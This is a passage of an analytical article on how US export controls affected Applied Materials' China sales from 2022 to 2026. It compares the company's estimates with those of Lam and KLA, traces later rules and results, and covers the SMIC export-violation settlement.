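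Applied's higher forecast had more to do with the supply of parts than with China. *Applied Materials forecasts strong Q1 revenue on easing supply chain woes* (Datta, 2022) attributed it to hopes that the company could obtain more parts and meet pent-up demand. Its backlog had risen 62% in a year to $19 billion. In iTnews Asia's *Applied Materials forecasts strong first quarter revenue growth*, the analyst Kinngai Chan cautioned that the company's performance reflected "past strength in semiconductor demand". Vivek Arya of Bank of America pressed Hill about weakening demand, since some memory makers planned to cut their spending by half or more. Hill acknowledged that customers, mostly memory makers, had delayed and reduced orders, but would not say by how much.

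Applied's shares rose 31% between midday on 13 October, the day after the forecast cut, and the close on 17 November. Most of that recovery was probably not specific to Applied, because the Philadelphia semiconductor index also rebounded strongly. The 2% rise after the results is also weak evidence of how investors viewed the $2.5 billion estimate, because they learned of it together with a record quarter and a strong forecast. They may also have paid more attention to the net range, which included the $1.6 billion a year that October's forecast had implied.

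### Lam's and KLA's estimates

Applied's two large US competitors had published their own estimates in October. Lam expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of sales in calendar 2023. KLA's *Letter to Shareholders* (2022) put KLA's loss at $600 million to $900 million. The table compares each loss with the company's most recent quarterly sales, multiplied by four.

| | Period | Estimated loss | Share of annualized sales | Basis |
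|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | Fiscal 2023 | up to $2.5 billion | up to 9% | Orders from affected customers |
| Lam | Calendar 2023 | $2 billion to $2.5 billion | 10% to 12% | Expected sales, including some growth over 2022 |
| KLA | Calendar 2023 | $600 million to $900 million | 6% to 8% | Backlog and forecast of future orders |

All three estimates include services, which made up 10% to 15% of KLA's and about 20% of Applied's first-quarter loss. Lam, like Applied, left out the multinationals. KLA's estimate does not account for tools it could sell to other customers, though the company expected to redirect some.

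Lam was the most exposed relative to its size, probably because it depended more on memory makers, including YMTC. Memory makers bought 52% of Lam's systems in the quarter ending in September, compared with 29% of Applied's in the quarter ending in October.

Lam also expected a lower gross margin because, Bettinger said, "we lost some very profitable customers in the China region". That supports Hill's explanation of Applied's margin loss. Unlike Applied, Lam did not expect a significant inventory charge, because it thought it could rework most of the equipment meant for those customers.

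### The warning about foreign competitors

The November estimate covered sales that Applied could lose in one year. The company's annual report also warned of a longer-term risk that foreign competitors might displace it in China if it could not obtain licenses. US companies list many risks in these reports, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning that something "may" happen does not mean the company expects it. But Applied also wrote that the new rules had already "increased our exposure to foreign competition".

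Losing a tool sale to a competitor can cost far more than the price of the machine. The competitor also gains years of spare parts and maintenance sales, and would benefit from the high renewal rates that Dickerson cited as a strength. Tokyo Electron of Japan, which makes deposition and etch tools, was an obvious candidate to win such sales. When Applied reported its results, the US government was still trying to persuade Japan and European governments to adopt similar restrictions.

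An agreement with those governments would not stop Chinese toolmakers. Applied's report also listed government support for local competitors as a risk, and named China and Korea as markets where the company faced many such challenges.

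## Applied's China business and the later rules, 2023 to 2026

Applied Materials' sales in China barely changed in fiscal 2023, although the company had expected to lose up to $2.5 billion of sales there that year. They were about $7.2 billion, compared with $7.25 billion in fiscal 2022, and made up 27% of the company's total sales, which rose to a record $26.5 billion.

Applied's China sales stayed low for the first nine months of fiscal 2023, then doubled in the last quarter. China accounted for 44% of that quarter's sales of about $6.7 billion, or nearly $3 billion. Subtracting this from the annual figure leaves an average of about $1.4 billion for each of the first three quarters, close to the $1.34 billion in the quarter when the October 2022 rules were issued.

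### Mature chips and older DRAM

According to Applied Materials' *Q1 Fiscal 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), strong sales of tools for making ICAPS chips more than made up for lower sales of tools for memory and advanced logic in the quarter that ended in January. ICAPS is Applied's name for chips used in connected devices, communications, cars, power supplies and sensors, most of which chipmakers produce with older technology. Sales of chipmaking systems rose 13% from a year earlier, to $5.16 billion. Dickerson, the chief executive, now expected spending on ICAPS equipment to grow in 2023, while spending fell for memory and slipped a little for advanced logic.

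These worldwide figures do not show how much of the new demand came from China. But Hill, the finance chief, had said in November 2022 that most of Applied's business in China was in mature chips, and a boom in those chips would have helped Applied more in China than almost anywhere else.

The services segment also did better than Applied had expected. Applied had forecast sales of $1.33 billion for the January quarter, the first full quarter under the rules, but they came to about $1.37 billion, nearly 4% more than a year earlier. The segment's annual sales grew from $5.5 billion in fiscal 2022 to $6.4 billion in fiscal 2025. Applied had lost some Chinese service contracts, but growth elsewhere soon more than made up for them.

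More surprisingly, close to $500 million of Applied's China sales in the last quarter of fiscal 2023 came from equipment for trailing-edge DRAM, meaning memory chips a few generations behind the most advanced. These chips had a half-pitch above the rules' 18-nanometer threshold, so Applied could sell most tools for making them without a license once it knew what the fab produced.

The kind of clarification that Hill had hoped for in November 2022, and that KLA reported receiving in April 2023, probably made the shipments possible. If so, at least some of these orders may have been part of the original $2.5 billion. One quarter's DRAM shipments would then have come close to the low end of the $500 million to $1 billion that Applied hoped to recover over the whole year.

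However, DRAM explains only about a third of the jump in China sales. Without it, China sales would still have been about $2.5 billion that quarter, over $1 billion more than the average of the previous three quarters.

### Why the totals cannot show what the rules cost

The cost of the rules is the difference between what Applied sold and what it would have sold without them, which nobody can observe. Flat sales of $7.2 billion are consistent with no loss, or with a loss of $2 billion if sales in China would otherwise have grown to $9.2 billion. That would have required a large increase of 27% in a year, but Applied's China sales rose by about 40% in fiscal 2024, to roughly $10.1 billion.

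The rules also increased some of the sales they still allowed, because customers in China switched to making mature chips or bought equipment early for fear of further controls. Comparing Applied's China sales from one year to the next therefore understates the sales that Applied lost because of the rules.

Events unrelated to the export rules could also have a large effect on Applied's business. In February 2023 Applied cut $250 million from its forecast for the next quarter because of a cybersecurity incident at one supplier. That was half of what it had expected the rules to cost it in the January quarter.

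| Fiscal year | Total sales | China's share | China sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $25.8 billion | 28% | $7.25 billion |
| 2023 | $26.5 billion | 27% | about $7.2 billion |
| 2024 | $27.2 billion | 37% | about $10.1 billion |
| 2025 | $28.4 billion | 30% | about $8.5 billion |
| 2026, third quarter only | $9.12 billion | 28% | about $2.6 billion |

Hill's prepared remarks in February 2023 did not update the estimate of $1.5 billion to $2 billion in net losses. The closest thing to a later measurement came in Applied Materials' *Q4 Fiscal 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), where Hill said the restrictions affected about 10% of the Chinese market in fiscal 2024 and more than twice that share a year later.

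Those percentages describe the Chinese equipment market, so estimating Applied's lost sales from them requires an assumption. If Applied would have won the same share of the closed part of the market as it won of the open part, it lost about $1 billion of sales in fiscal 2024 and at least $1.9 billion in fiscal 2025, when it sold about $7.6 billion of chipmaking systems and services in China. The fiscal 2024 figure is well below the $1.5 billion to $2 billion predicted for fiscal 2023, even though the Chinese market had grown since then. This suggests that the prediction was somewhat high or that Applied recovered more than it had hoped. The comparison is rough because Applied may be stronger or weaker in advanced fabs than in mature ones.

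### From October 2023 to the affiliates rule

BIS revised its equipment controls in October 2023, and Applied told investors the next month that it expected "no incremental material impact". This was plausible because the revision mostly tightened controls around advanced Chinese fabs, which Applied already could not supply. Applied's China business peaked the following quarter at 45% of total sales, by the company's later account.

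The next round of controls, on 2 December 2024, hurt Applied more. BIS required licenses for more types of equipment and added 140 organizations to the Entity List, including Chinese toolmakers and chipmakers. Applied expected the changes to reduce its fiscal 2025 sales by about $400 million.

Entity listings can hurt a toolmaker more than technical thresholds do. The October 2022 rules apply to individual buildings, but an Entity Listing covers the whole organization, so it can also cut off sales to a customer's mature-chip lines. By then, equipment for making mature chips accounted for most of Applied's sales in China.

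In September 2025 BIS extended the same restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones. Applied could previously have sold most tools without a license to an unlisted fab that made power chips on an old process, even if a listed company owned 60% of it. Under the affiliates rule, Applied needed a license for those sales and had to find out who owned each of its customers.

Applied estimated that the affiliates rule would cut its sales by $110 million in the last quarter of fiscal 2025 and by $600 million in fiscal 2026. Parameter's *Applied Materials AMAT stock slides on China demand warning* reported that the rule had blocked the $110 million of shipments until it was temporarily reversed after Presidents Trump and Xi met.

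The United States suspended the rule for one year from 10 November 2025. Applied's fiscal 2026 ran from 27 October 2025 to 25 October 2026, so the rule was in force for only the first two weeks of that year, too briefly to test the $600 million estimate properly. The $110 million also partly reflected delayed shipments, because once the suspension began, Applied could ship goods held up in October.

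The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless the government extended it. Three days later, Applied forecast sales of $11.1 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus $500 million. The forecast does little to show whether the company expected the rule to return, because a loss of $600 million a year, or about $150 million a quarter, is much smaller than the $500 million margin.

### The slowdown and the job cuts of 2025

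Export rules were only one reason for the fall in China sales from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2025. In August 2025, Applied Materials' *Earnings Release* (2025) predicted lower sales for the following quarter, partly because of "digestion of capacity in China". Digestion is the industry's word for a pause in orders while customers start using the machines they have already bought.

Applied's sales to China then fell by nearly $600 million in one quarter, from 35% of its total sales to 29%. Total sales fell by about $500 million, so China accounted for the entire decline. The $110 million that the affiliates rule had blocked was about a fifth of the drop in China. Much of the rest probably came from Chinese customers buying less while they absorbed tools they already had, which gives some support to Timothy Arcuri's suggestion in November 2022 that Chinese companies were ordering tools well ahead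 of demand.

Applied announced in October 2025 that it would cut about 4% of its workforce, or more than 1,400 jobs. Its sales had just grown by 4% to another record, although Dickerson said that trade restrictions had slowed that growth. The Chinese technology site DoNews nonetheless ran a headline on its page about the company, *应用材料*, blaming US export controls for reducing Applied's revenue.

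The company gave a different reason for the cuts. Hill said they would let Applied expand more productively, and Dickerson said it was adopting AI and digital tools and streamlining its organization. The loss of Chinese business may still have influenced the decision, since expecting weaker sales in one of its largest markets would give Applied more reason to save money. But the cuts did not begin a long contraction. Applied added more than 1,500 people in manufacturing and customer support alone in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to Applied Materials' *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

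### Competitors in the closed part of the market

Dickerson told investors in November 2025 that Applied was "competing well and maintaining market share" in the areas where it could operate. Hill's figures imply that the restrictions closed more than a fifth of the Chinese market to Applied in fiscal 2025. If so, maintaining its share of the rest would still leave Applied with a smaller share of the whole Chinese market, unless no other supplier sold to the closed fabs either.

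Japan began to require licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands followed in September with controls on some lithography and deposition tools. These measures narrowed the gap between US and foreign controls that had worried Applied in its 2022 annual report, but did not close it, because both countries restricted only the tools they listed, not everything bound for an advanced fab. A Japanese company could therefore still supply unlisted tools, parts and engineers to some fabs that Applied could not. When BIS claimed authority over more foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands.

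Chinese toolmakers, which faced no such controls at home, had the most to gain. On the November 2025 call, an analyst asked how Applied's physical vapor deposition business, one of its traditional strengths, would grow as Chinese rivals emerged. According to StatementDog's Chinese-language summary, *應用材料 (AMAT) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, the company answered that the business had grown in 2025 and was doing well in the markets where it could compete. This is some evidence that local competitors had not yet displaced Applied from the business still open to it, but it does not show who was winning orders from the restricted fabs, where the long-term risk is greater.

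### Record sales in fiscal 2026

Applied's forecasts for China were wrong again in fiscal 2026, this time because they were too pessimistic. In November 2025, it expected spending on chipmaking equipment in China to fall in 2026 and did not expect the restrictions to change much. By August 2026, it expected its own China revenue to rise that calendar year, led by customers investing in 28 nm logic. The October 2022 rules had not restricted this kind of production, and Hill had predicted that some restricted customers would move to it.

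China accounted for 26% of Applied's sales of chipmaking systems and services in the quarter that ended in July 2026, or about $2.3 billion. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Materials Q3 2026* (2026) put China's share of all the company's sales at 28%, down from 35% a year earlier. The 28% figure is higher because it includes equipment for making display panels, much of which goes to China.

Applied sold about $2.6 billion in China, almost exactly as much as a year before. China's share of its total sales fell from 35% to 28% because total sales grew by $1.8 billion, and practically all of that growth came from other countries, where chipmakers were quickly adding capacity for AI chips and the memory used with them.

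That race drove the results Applied published on 12 November 2026. Fourth-quarter sales rose 53% from a year earlier to $10.41 billion, and fiscal 2026 sales rose 21% to $34.45 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Applied Materials Revenue Rises 53% to Record $10.41 Billion* (2026). Quarterly sales of chipmaking systems rose from $4.88 billion to $7.99 billion, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Applied Materials posts impressive 53% jump in revenue as it beats expectations*.

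This growth is mostly in the advanced chips that the rules try to keep China from making. In November 2022, Hill predicted that lost Chinese demand for advanced chips would reappear in other countries. Demand for advanced equipment outside China rose greatly, but the AI boom would have caused much of that increase even without export controls, so the increase is weak evidence for the prediction.

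### The SMIC case

Applied also faced a long investigation over sales to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. This investigation is easy to confuse with Applied's response to the October 2022 rules. After the US government put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, Applied needed a license to send it US equipment.

Applied sent ion implanters for SMIC from the United States to its subsidiary in South Korea for assembly, and the subsidiary then shipped them to China. Neither company applied for a license, according to BIS (2026). BIS dated the shipments to 2021 and 2022 and valued the goods at about $126 million.

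BIS treated the implanters as American equipment throughout, so sending them through Korea did not remove the need for a license. Assembly there would have done so only if it had turned them into foreign products outside the reach of US rules.

Applied made these shipments before the October 2022 rules existed, and the case did not involve the technical thresholds in those rules. The sales were illegal because of who the buyer was. Applied could have sold the same machines without a license to an unlisted Chinese company.

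Applied received a subpoena in August 2022 for information about shipments to certain customers in China, and disclosed it to investors. The case attracted much more attention in November 2023, when Reuters reported that US prosecutors were criminally investigating the SMIC shipments. Applied said it was cooperating with the government and committed to following export controls and other laws. Its shares fell after the report, but it had published its quarterly results the same day, including the sudden rise in China's share to 44%, so the size of the fall is a poor measure of how much the investigation alone worried investors.

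Applied settled with BIS on 12 February 2026 and agreed to pay about $252 million. The penalty was the legal maximum of twice the value of the goods, and the second-highest BIS had ever imposed. Applied also agreed to audit its export compliance program several times and to certify its compliance to BIS each year. BIS said that the compliance staff and senior trade and production executives responsible for the shipments no longer worked for the company.

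Applied reported its results for the January quarter on the day of the settlement. The penalty was about 14% of that quarter's operating income of $1.83 billion (Applied Materials, 2026).
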